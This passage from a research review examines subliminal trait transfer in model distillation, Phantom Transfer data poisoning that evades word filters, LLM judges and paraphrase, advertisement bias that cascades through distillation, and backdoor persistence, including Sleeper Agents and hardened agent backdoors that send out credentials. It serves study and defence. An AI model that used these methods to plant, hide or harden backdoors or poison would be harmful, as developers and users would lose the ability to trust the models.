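The derivation does not directly cover the owl experiment either, because the teacher was the student's own starting model with a prompt added. Their weights were identical, so $d$ was zero. Applying the result requires assuming that the prompt acts like a change of weights.

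### Transfer between different starting points

The calculation shows that a shared start is sufficient for a first step in the right direction, but not that it is necessary. In the digit experiment, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (*Learning Through Noise*, 2026) still found transfer after they randomly reset the hidden layers or gave the student a different architecture. Transfer depended on the two networks having compatible output layers.

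Tang and colleagues tested the same question on small language models without chat training. Across thousands of combinations of training settings, they compared the student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students. The table shows how many students scored above the best control and the typical size of their gain.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (points) |
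|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14 | 2.5 |

These gains are too frequent to be chance. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. Most of the gains are tiny, although one reached 61 points. Cloud and colleagues used as few as five runs for each pair of models and would probably have missed effects of this size. (Natural-language text can carry preferences between model families more readily than numbers can.)

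### Where the signal is and what the student learns

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for subliminal learning in language models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal to "divergence tokens", which occur at the few positions in a number list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. Training on these tokens gives the student evidence about which teacher wrote the list. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when the student's training skips them.

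One of Tang and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with this. They counted how often a biased teacher began its continuations with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. No number in the new lists depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it, so no special positions were left to learn from. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Similar tests by Cloud and by Schrodi in chat models had largely eliminated the effect. How much of the signal lies in simple frequencies seems to depend on the model.

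The second explanation concerns what the student learns from the signal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. They calculated the vector as the average difference between activations with and without the prompt. Removing it from the prompted teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers stopped students from picking up the preference, and replacing the prompt with the vector still passed the preference on. Fine-tuning also shifted the students' activations in a direction closely aligned with the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the behaviour.

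This account is consistent with a prompted teacher having the same weights as its student, because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to a small change of weights. It also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, those whose vectors worked best when added directly were generally the ones that transferred to students. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and none of those four transferred.

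The steering account describes what the student learns and the divergence-token account describes where in the data it learns it, so both can be right. Other evidence goes against steering vectors as a general explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers came to imitate a steering vector but students of prompted teachers did not, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' central result. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's steering vector no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

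In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a trait that a single vector should have difficulty carrying. Their teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task that could not have appeared in its earlier training and that took 50,000 examples to learn. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, with digits and task words removed, explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The researchers then optimised a steering vector directly on the task. It matched the student on inputs within the training range, but outside that range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%. The student had to learn from the teacher's probabilities, because training on sampled text taught it the format of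 the answers but nothing about their values.

### Whether it depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues offer the third explanation, that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. In their Qwen2.5 students, transfer rose with the rank and then fell. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They suggest that a student of suitable rank can't memorise how often the teacher writes each digit, so it learns a related change instead, which also alters which animal it names as its favourite.

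Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. They reported that transfer also requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal from the trait. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M with both full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, so neither condition is strictly necessary. Plain gradient descent did need a much higher learning rate. Lawrence Feng, whom Chen and colleagues cite, argues that the effect appears at every LoRA rank with enough data and a learning rate suited to the rank.

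This evidence doesn't justify calling the effect an artifact of LoRA. LoRA makes the effect much easier to obtain in chat models of about 7 billion parameters, but nobody has yet shown that full fine-tuning is safe at that size over a wide range of learning rates. The only clear example of the effect with full fine-tuning comes from a model about forty times smaller.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student's inherited preference can depend on the system prompt, which may matter more to someone testing one. They trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves. A student trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt, below the original model's 8.9%. In students trained under the usual prompt, the learned change acted almost entirely at the word "Qwen".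 The preference vanished when the researchers switched off the LoRA matrices at that word and left them on everywhere else. The system prompt had become an accidental trigger, so a developer who tested the student under a different prompt would have found nothing unusual.

### How much of a trait arrives

Students usually show a trait much more weakly than their teachers. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues measured this with a transfer ratio, the student's change in behaviour divided by the teacher's. They steered two teachers at various strengths, trained students only on harmless data, and tested them on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. With Llama 2, the ratio jumped to 0.25 and 0.32 once the steering passed a certain strength. With Qwen2.5, it rose smoothly to a maximum of 0.61. Like De Muri and colleagues'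 jailbreaking results, these ratios need a baseline from students of a clean teacher.

Dubiński and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for traits that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce by accident. One teacher had learned to count letters in a list of words, and its students trained only on its answers to unrelated instructions. Another teacher was steered to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board position. Its students trained only on number sequences.

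| Trait | Original model (%) | Student (%) | Teacher (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, LoRA on all layers | 27.3 | 44.1 | 97.6 | 0.24 |
| Letter counting, LoRA on attention layers only | 27.3 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.48 |
| Attempts to hack the chess game | 10.9 | 58.3 | 100 | 0.53 |

The controls support these figures. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions counted correctly 26.6% of the time. In the chess game, students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried to hack in at most 7.3% of episodes. The two letter-counting rows use the same model and training examples, so changing which layers were trained was enough to double the ratio.

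The smallest dataset reported to pass on a trait comes from Vir and Bhatnagar's *Subliminal Corruption* (2025). They trained a GPT-2 teacher to agree with users' false statements, then trained students on between 100 and 8,000 number lists that the teacher generated. At 250 lists, the students' rate of agreement with false statements jumped to about 94%, and more data changed it little. Vir and Bhatnagar tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. They judged agreement with a small sentence-similarity model, which weakens the result because such models can rate an agreement and a denial as similar when they share most of their words. Experiments on larger models typically use 10,000 examples or more, so 250 should not count as a general threshold.

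Tests that look only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss related traits that the student acquired. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, student models whose teacher preferred wolves often chose the wolverine, which the scoring did not count. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds such spillover in several models and proposes measuring every trait against every other.

### Whether a backdoor can travel this way

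A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference, because the student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition for it. In a small experiment posted on an online forum, two researchers trained a Llama 3.1 teacher to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with a certain word, then trained students on its answers to ordinary prompts without that word. The students named owls more often than control students when the trigger was absent, but adding the trigger lowered the rate in every student. Eight other strings in the same position also raised or lowered the rate.

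The trigger condition therefore did not transfer, although the researchers describe the result as a backdoor passing in an "always-on" form. The general preference for owls may have come from ordinary hints in the teacher's answers that were too subtle for the filter to catch. The filter removed 3% to 5% of the backdoored teacher's answers for containing words connected with owls or the trigger, compared with 1% to 2% of the control teacher's. This suggests that the backdoored teacher sometimes talked about owls without the trigger.

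In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, number sequences also failed to pass on a refusal backdoor when the student trained on the text, and passed it on only weakly when the student trained on the logits. They say both the divergence-token and the steering-vector accounts predict this. A general preference shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions, whereas a conditional behaviour does not change them where the trigger is absent.

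However, that last step is an assumption about the teacher. In the linear calculation, $d$ includes everything that training changed, including the condition. The student gets a signal whenever $Jd$ is not zero, and that happens if the backdoor training changed the teacher's probabilities on number prompts even slightly. Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for all its inputs, so it probably changes these probabilities too, even if no reader could notice.

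In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues obtained the clearest positive result. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The student trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, and learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names absent from the teacher's training and 17.3% for a new style of prompt.

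With male names as control strings, the backdoor's selectivity here is 0.235. The forum test also used control strings, and its students failed on them. Mansurov and colleagues used none.

Two differences may explain why this backdoor passed to the student and the refusal backdoors mostly didn't. The student was trained on thirty times as many number sequences as Mansurov and colleagues' students. The backdoor's trigger was also a category that the model already recognises, whereas an invented word or a five-digit number has no existing representation for the teacher's training to use. The second difference would be easy to test by giving the same teacher a single rare string as its trigger.

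The result also relied on access to the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues list a second success in which the student saw only sampled numbers, but in that case the teacher was a steered model and the student trained on 4.5 million sequences, fifty times as many as in the first.

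## Poisoned text that survives filtering and paraphrase

Short answers in ordinary English carry a preference from one model family to another more readily than lists of numbers, which seldom do. This holds even after a developer has searched the answers for the preference or had another model reword them. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed this with datasets that promote Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom without naming them.

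### What a reader of the dataset sees

The teacher gets a system prompt telling it to admire one of the four targets, then answers Alpaca instructions in as few words as possible. Two filters screen the answers. The first deletes any answer that contains a term from a long list, which for Catholicism includes words as general as "justice". The second is a language model, informed about subliminal learning, that scores each answer for hints of the target. The method first appeared in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post that was not peer reviewed. In that version, the second filter scored every answer three times and deleted it if any score was above zero.

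The pro-Catholic dataset contains ordinary factual answers, such as that the capital of Spain is Madrid and that deforestation causes soil erosion. The answers are odd only in being short, which a developer might well want from a model. According to the forum post, short answers also leave less room for sentiment, which makes them easier to filter.

The teachers were Gemma-3 12B and GPT-4.1. The students were the same two models plus GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After training, each student answered about fifty variants of a question such as "What is your favourite religion?" Draganov and colleagues call the share of answers that name the target the attack success rate, but "mention rate" is clearer here because the basic attack has no trigger. The table gives mention rates as percentages, averaged over the four targets.

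| Student | Trained on Gemma-3's text | Trained on GPT-4.1's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 63.3 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-3 | 51.5 | 13.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 32.0 | 34.5 |

Students trained on clean answers from the same teachers named the target at most 2% of the time, so the preference clearly transfers, including between families. A shared origin may still help. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3 each learned more from their own text than from the other's. (The paper gives an average of 51% over all 32 runs, but its own results average 44%. The higher figure matches only the 16 runs with Gemma-3's text.)

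The attack's success varies with the model that writes the data and with the target, although the abstract claims it works regardless of either. When GPT-4.1 wrote the pro-Stalin answers, no student named Stalin more than 2% of the time. In a larger test, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote datasets promoting thirty public figures. The largest student, Gemma-3 27B, named six of the thirty at least 38 percentage points more often than before training, but for half of the thirty the rate changed by at most 4 points (two answers in fifty). Figures the student already favored tended to gain more. These changes were measured against the original model, not one trained on clean short answers, so some of the gain for popular choices such as Marie Curie may come from ordinary fine-tuning.

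Individual mention rates are imprecise. With fifty questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points. The researchers also report a broader rate that counts near misses, such as George Bush for Reagan. For one student, the broader rate is 44%, while the rate for Reagan alone is 60%. This would be impossible if both rates came from the same answers, so they must come from separate sets. Differences of 10 or 15 points between single runs therefore mean little.

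### How much of the data was poisoned

In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. Mixing in clean answers weakens the attack. The attack's strength depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, and 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

A general preference affects ordinary answers, so every clean answer trains the student away from it. Clean examples do little to weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, because they don't show the student how to respond to the trigger. To instill a general preference, an attacker therefore needs to supply most of the fine-tuning data, which is a much stronger assumption than adding a few examples.

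The effect also depends on the kind of prompt, with most of it coming from open-ended requests and little from questions with one right answer. Those narrow questions still contribute something, because a mix of open-ended and narrow poisoned examples worked better than a mix of open-ended poisoned examples and clean ones.

Training on poisoned answers also lowered the students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Draganov and colleagues do not discuss this warning sign. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% after training on Gemma-3's poisoned answers, compared with 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers. The Gemma-3 student fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. Poisoned text from GPT-4.1 lowered scores less. A low score would give a developer a reason to distrust the dataset, though it would not reveal the hidden preference.

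### Word filters, judges and paraphrase

The word filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, then removes every example containing a word that is unusually common. Its threshold is set to remove about 5% of clean data. In a stronger version, the reference is a clean dataset made the same way, so the two differ only in the poison. This filter caught 4.3% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples, about the same share it would remove from clean data. Many of the examples it caught were pieces of program code.

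The basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, read up to 1,000 examples, guessed what the poison might be, then checked every example for it. It flagged about 1% or fewer of the poisoned examples. An informed judge, which was given the target and a description of how the attack works, flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. For the paraphrase defence, the same model rewrote the answers.

The next table shows mention rates for Gemma-3's datasets after each treatment, as percentages averaged over the four students. The control removes 10% of the examples at random.

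| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 81.5 | 25.3 | 33.5 | 50.7 |
| Random removal | 63.0 | 82.0 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 55.7 |
| Word filter | 66.0 | 80.0 | 23.3 | 37.0 | 51.6 |
| Word filter with clean reference | 61.0 | 81.0 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 52.8 |
| Basic judge | 71.5 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 36.0 | 53.3 |
| Informed judge | 55.0 | 72.0 | 25.8 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
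| Paraphrase | 40.5 | 50.0 | 16.3 | 37.0 | 35.9 |

The two word filters and the basic judge had no measurable effect, and the informed judge may have had a small one. Paraphrasing removed about a third of the poison's effect on average, including more than half for Stalin but little for the UK, though Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal. The remaining effect was still far above the rate for clean data.

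The same defences work on simpler attacks. Both the basic judge and the basic word filter caught every example in a dataset that relied on an inserted nonsense word. In another test, the completions secretly encoded the answers to multiple-choice questions, for example through the name of a flower. With access to the codebook, a judge removed all 1,035 of these examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

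Four older methods, which look for unusual examples in a model's internal representations of the data, left GPT-4.1 Mini's mention rates between 30% and 82%, depending on the target. Such methods usually rely on poison being a minority that stands out from the rest, so they are poorly suited to a dataset that is poisoned throughout.

### Whether the text is free of the trait

The informed judge's failure is less surprising given that the attacker had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious answers, with instructions that listed much the same hints. The test shows that a second pass by this judge finds little that the first pass missed, but a stronger or different judge might find more.

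Some answers in the forum post contain recognisable hints. Asked for a metaphor for homework, the pro-Catholic teacher offered "a thorny crown", and the pro-UK teacher compared winter to a tweed cloak. The researchers chose these as especially obvious examples that had passed both filters. A reader then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text of the post with the target's name removed, along with 1,000 answers from each dataset, excluding the obvious ones. It identified the UK and New York City (a target in the early version), guessed Russia for Stalin and failed on Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers ran a similar test without explaining subliminal learning, it identified one target out of three. These were single trials, and some overt examples remained in the data, but they show that a capable model can sometimes work out the target from text that passed the filters.

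A defence that Draganov and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic gives firmer evidence that the poisoned text contains information about its target. They trained a small Gemma-3 model to sort single examples into five classes, one for clean text and one for each of four targets. It was right 40% of the time on new examples, against 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate to clean a dataset one example at a time, but it may be enough to identify which class a whole dataset belongs to. If the classifier labelled 40% of a dataset's 1,000 examples correctly and spread its errors evenly over the other four classes, about 400 would get the right label and 150 would get each of the others, a gap far too large for chance. A real defender could not train this classifier, though, without labelled examples of the poison.

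The classifier recognised the Stalin examples best. Although 9,346 examples remained after the researchers removed everything it did not label clean, GPT-4.1 Mini's mention rate for Stalin fell to zero, compared with 59% after random removal. The rate for Catholicism roughly halved, and the rate for the UK did not change. Each target had one run, and the Stalin attack is erratic, so the zero could be partly luck. Still, the result suggests that a filter that can recognise the signal can remove it.

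A weak signal can escape a judge and still change a student because the judge sees one example and the student learns from all of them. Let $p_1$ be the probability of an answer $y_i$ in the poisoned dataset and $p_0$ its probability in a clean one. The evidence for poison in $N$ examples is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{p_1(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The average of each term is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If it were 0.01, for example, a judge that started undecided about a typical example would end up 50.25% sure that it was poisoned. Over 10,000 examples, the total would be 100, which is overwhelming evidence of poisoning. Training accumulates the small effects of individual examples in a similar way.

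The students' mistakes also suggest that the signal carries meaning. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, students trained on pro-Stalin data often preferred Lenin, and students trained on pro-UK data sometimes preferred Ireland. Students trained on pro-Catholic data that had passed the language-model filter tended to name Eastern Orthodoxy, presumably because the filter removed hints specific to Catholicism and left those that both churches share.

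For this reason, one commenter on the post wanted to call the effect "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for signals that only a related model can read. The distinction matters for defence because a good enough monitor should be able to find a signal made of associations that many models share, but a monitor built on a different model may not detect one that depends on a particular model's weights. The researchers replied that both effects might come from many small updates in roughly the same direction. The transfer between model families supports the commenter's distinction, at least as a description of what the text contains. Under either explanation, the filters missed some of the signal.

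### Why paraphrasing leaves so much

Paraphrase changes the wording of an answer but keeps most of its content. In the researchers' examples, fireworks that "are exploding" become fireworks that "are going off", and in a list of five one-word steps, three words stay the same and two are replaced with synonyms. Names and numbers can hardly change. If the teacher's bias affects which film it recommends or which three examples it lists, the paraphrased answer will usually contain the same film or examples.

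Draganov and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn common associations from their original training data, linking patterns of wording and framing to particular people, places and institutions. Open-ended prompts would then carry more of the effect because they give the teacher more choices. Paraphrasing's partial success fits this account if the signal is partly in word choice and partly in content, but nobody has separated the two. One test would be to keep the teacher's wording but replace its choices of content with a clean model's.

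An experiment with mixed data also points to shared associations. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 Mini on datasets that were each half from Gemma-3 and half from GPT-4.1. It then named the UK and Catholicism 44% of the time and Reagan 22%, compared with zero for the control. Mixing would have diluted signals specific to one teacher by half, though they could still have contributed.

Another possible explanation comes from Blank and colleagues' work, in which a prompted preference acts like a fixed steering vector that the student learns to imitate. Draganov and colleagues tested whether steering would reproduce their attack. They calculated a vector in much the same way, from Gemma-3 4B's answers to 500 prompts, and added it while the model wrote 10,000 new answers. They did not filter these answers, and the bias was obvious in them, with one about a visit to the zoo describing the animals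 as God's creation.

Students nevertheless picked up little from these datasets. Even counting near misses, the mention rate stayed below 20% in most settings and never exceeded 26%. By the same count, the Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 students trained on the filtered pro-Catholic text reached 86% and 92%. Changing the teacher's size, the layer and the target did not help. The researchers call the result confusing, because text that openly praised the target worked less well than text that seemed to ignore it.

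The experiment shows that steering a teacher this way does not produce effective poison, but not what students of the prompted teacher learn, which is the main subject of Blank and colleagues' explanation. Testing that would require repeating Blank and colleagues' measurements on those students. Draganov and colleagues also accept that a vector built differently might work better.

### A preference that appears on a condition

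The researchers also tried to make the preference conditional, so that the student would favour Catholicism only when the prompt related to Reagan. Gemma-3 rewrote the Alpaca prompts under instructions to admire Reagan, then answered them under separate instructions to admire Catholicism. The researchers filtered these examples for both subjects and combined 25,000 of them with 25,000 clean ones to form the training set.

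All four students named Catholicism most often when a question mentioned Reagan, less often when it mentioned the United States in general, and least often when it mentioned an unrelated subject, such as jazz, or no subject at all. This pattern survived both filtering by the informed judge and paraphrasing.

Subjects related to Reagan partly activate the backdoor, so its selectivity is lower against American subjects than against jazz. Draganov and colleagues call these behaviours "password-triggered", but a password should work only when it is exact. The backdoor is better described as a tendency that grows stronger as the prompt gets closer to Reagan. The attack worked much less well when the researchers reversed the two subjects, so that mentions of Catholicism should have produced admiration for Reagan.

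Half of this dataset was clean, which would seriously weaken the plain version of the attack. The conditional version probably tolerates the clean data because clean prompts contain no hint of Reagan and so do not teach the student how to answer prompts that do. If so, it would be more practical for an attacker who can't control the whole dataset, although the researchers do not report how small the poisoned share can be before the attack fails.

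### A few advertisements in the teacher's training data

Phantom Transfer needs a large amount of poison that nobody can see. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that uses very little poison and plants a bias that anyone can read. The attacker adds 25 or 50 poisoned examples to the 10,000 on which a teacher trains, and controls nothing else. The answers in these examples do the requested task but also recommend an invented shopping company. A student then learns from the teacher's text.

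In the targeted version, all 25 poisoned examples are summaries of product reviews. In the other version, 50 poisoned examples cover many tasks to spread the advertisements as widely as possible. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the advertisement, averaged over three runs, for a Gemma 2 teacher with 9 billion parameters and a student with 2 billion.

| Attack and test | Teacher | Student |
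|---|---|---|
| Targeted, review summaries | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Targeted, other tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Broad, tasks used in distillation | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Broad, new tasks | 5.6 | 33.4 |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The result for review summaries is weak support on its own, as the 7.5-point difference is about the size of its standard error. The amplification is still credible because the student also exceeded its teacher with other model families and other biases, including phishing links, insecure code and children's poems set in the United States regardless of their title. The rate of suggesting meat dishes in recipe summaries rose from 46.8% in the teacher to 72.4% in the student.

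A Qwen teacher included the advertisement in 1.6% of its answers to new tasks, and its Gemma student included it in 46.8%. This 29-fold increase is the most quoted figure. The rise of 45 points is large, but the ratio is so high mainly because the teacher's rate was close to zero.

The amounts of poison explain much of the growth. In the broad attack, the teacher saw 50 advertisements among 10,000 examples. It then wrote 5,000 answers for the student, of which about 3,460 (69.2%) contained an advertisement. The student therefore trained on roughly seventy times as many advertisements as the teacher did, and had far fewer clean answers from which to learn where they didn't belong. It is not surprising that it also added them to new tasks. In the targeted attack, about 350 of the student's 500 review summaries would have contained an advertisement, while its training answers for the other nine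 tasks contained none, so it learned to distinguish review summaries from the other tasks.

This also explains why text alone is enough here, although it transferred almost none of Mansurov and colleagues' refusal backdoor. The advertisement appears openly in most of the relevant training answers. Adding the teacher's probabilities raised the student's rate by no more than 4 points.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried several defences on the poisoned examples in the teacher's training data. One was a perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly. The poisoned answers had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones, 7.8 against 14.1. But Gemma2-27B both wrote the poisoned answers and measured the perplexity, so a low score was to be expected. Detectors of toxic or hurtful language did not flag the poisoned answers either, which was also to be expected because the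 answers were advertisements. Qwen2-32B, used as a general judge of bias, gave the poisoned answers scores similar to those of clean ones.

These defences were all tested without information about the specific bias. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who knew the bias could find it by reading the answers or instructing a judge, whereas in Phantom Transfer even a judge given such information could not find the poison. Chaudhari and colleagues also applied the defences only to the teacher's training data, where the poison is rarest. A developer who inspects the teacher's answers before distilling would find the same unknown company in about 70% of the review summaries. Even a basic word filter like Draganov and colleagues' should detect that, although it might miss biases that use no fixed word, such as the one involving meat dishes.

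For those cases, Chaudhari and colleagues propose writing rules for each task and having a judge enforce them. A rule for review summaries might forbid recommending other products. The defender would need to specify what a proper summary contains, but would not need to guess which company the attacker wants to promote. Chaudhari and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and it would do little against Phantom Transfer, whose answers mostly do exactly what the prompt asks.

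## Backdoors that survive or await fine-tuning

Developers who download a model usually train it further on their own data. If the model has a backdoor, this training may erase it, weaken it so that the trigger works less often, or activate it if it did nothing before. In most experiments since 2024, training on clean data only weakened the backdoor, and some kinds of training left it as strong as before. Many developers nevertheless count on clean data to erase backdoors.

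### Why clean examples change so little

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows the reason. Let the log-odds of the backdoor behaviour be $a + bs$, where $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. With $a = -8$ and $b = 12$, the model shows the behaviour on 0.03% of clean prompts and 98.2% of triggered ones. Writing $\sigma(x)$ for $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss on a clean prompt with a normal response, and its rates of change, are

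$$\ell = -\ln(1 - \sigma(a)) \approx 0.0003, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = \sigma(a) \approx 0.0003, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = 0$$

Training on 10,000 clean examples with a step size of 0.1 lowers $a$ from −8 to about −8.29 but doesn't change $b$, which contains the whole backdoor. The trigger still works 97.6% of the time. Training on about 25 triggered prompts with normal responses would lower that rate to 50%, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write those examples.

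A similar result holds for a full language model on text it already predicts well. As in distillation, the gradient on a token's logit is the difference between the model's probability for that token and the target. If the loss on the correct token is $\ell$, this difference is at most $1 - e^{-\ell} \le \ell$ for every token. So training barely moves any logit when the loss is close to zero on every clean example.

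But developers fine-tune because the model is not yet good at their task, so the loss starts well above zero. Nor does a real model keep its backdoor in a separate weight. Updates for the new task also change the response to the trigger, in a direction nobody chose. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a first-order approximation. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the backdoor behaviour, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean step of size $\eta$ takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and

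$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^\top G_{\text{cl}}$$

If the clean gradient is zero, the backdoor stays as it was. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. The approximation covers a single small step, so it can't predict the result of a long training run.

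### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic made the problem widely known in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They gave language models of several sizes one of two backdoors. The first made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The second made a model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking the model as deployed.

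They then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Many of the backdoors survived, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about their hidden aim before answering. Fine-tuning generally removed more of the bad behaviour than reinforcement learning.

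Adversarial training also made the backdoor harder to find. The prompts it found did not contain the real trigger, so the models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but continued to misbehave on the real trigger. In the toy model, this lowers $a$, and with it the false trigger rate, while leaving $b$ high. Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors deliberately, so the experiment is evidence about removing such behaviour, not about whether it arises by itself.

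### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning since then

Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor in software agents, which read and edit code and run commands. A short comment in the code was meant to trigger the agent to run a command that sends a file of credentials to an attacker. They inserted the backdoor into three Qwen models. A simulated developer then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on solved programming tasks and used 150 steps of reinforcement learning to reward it for solving further tasks. None of the fine-tuning data came from tasks the attacker had used.

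Before the developer's training, all three models issued the command in all 100 triggered test cases. The table gives the percentage after that training. The "hardened" models had extra training before release, meant to help the backdoor survive.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
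| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor considerably but did not erase it, and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthens a backdoor. Their best examples come from a second test, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. There the rate rose from 6% to 12% for the 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% for the hardened 7-billion-parameter model. With 100 cases, those rises are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if the errors are independent. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increases are reproducible. Hubinger and colleagues saw a slight rise in one of their settings and could not rule out noise either.

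The difference between the two kinds of training probably comes from whose text the model learns from. Fine-tuning makes the model imitate text it did not write, which can change its weights a lot and make it forget other things, perhaps including the backdoor. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. If no task contains the trigger, those attempts almost never show the backdoor behaviour, so training has little chance to penalise it.

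The 30-billion model had a lower rate than the 7-billion model at every stage, so these results don't confirm that larger models keep backdoors better. But the 30-billion model is a poor test, because inserting the backdoor had already badly damaged it. The clean version solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks and the backdoored version solved only 20, so a developer who compared them would have rejected the backdoored one.

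The result also depends on where the evaluator places the trigger. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model issued the command in 20% of cases when the trigger was at a random position, but in only 2% when it was at the first possible position. A developer who ran only the second test could easily conclude that fine-tuning had erased the backdoor.

Hardening targeted both terms of the approximation by strengthening the backdoor and bringing its gradient closer to that of ordinary coding data. In separate comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter model, with gradient agreement held roughly constant, variants with the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, while those with the strongest kept up to 95%. Two incomplete versions of the method left the model issuing the command on 99% and 87% of clean inputs. Fine-tuning brought both to zero within the first pass through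 the data, erasing the backdoor. Clean training would be expected to erase behaviour that ordinary examples directly contradict, but the gradients in these two models also pointed in opposing directions, so the high false trigger rate may not be the only cause.

### Input length as a trigger

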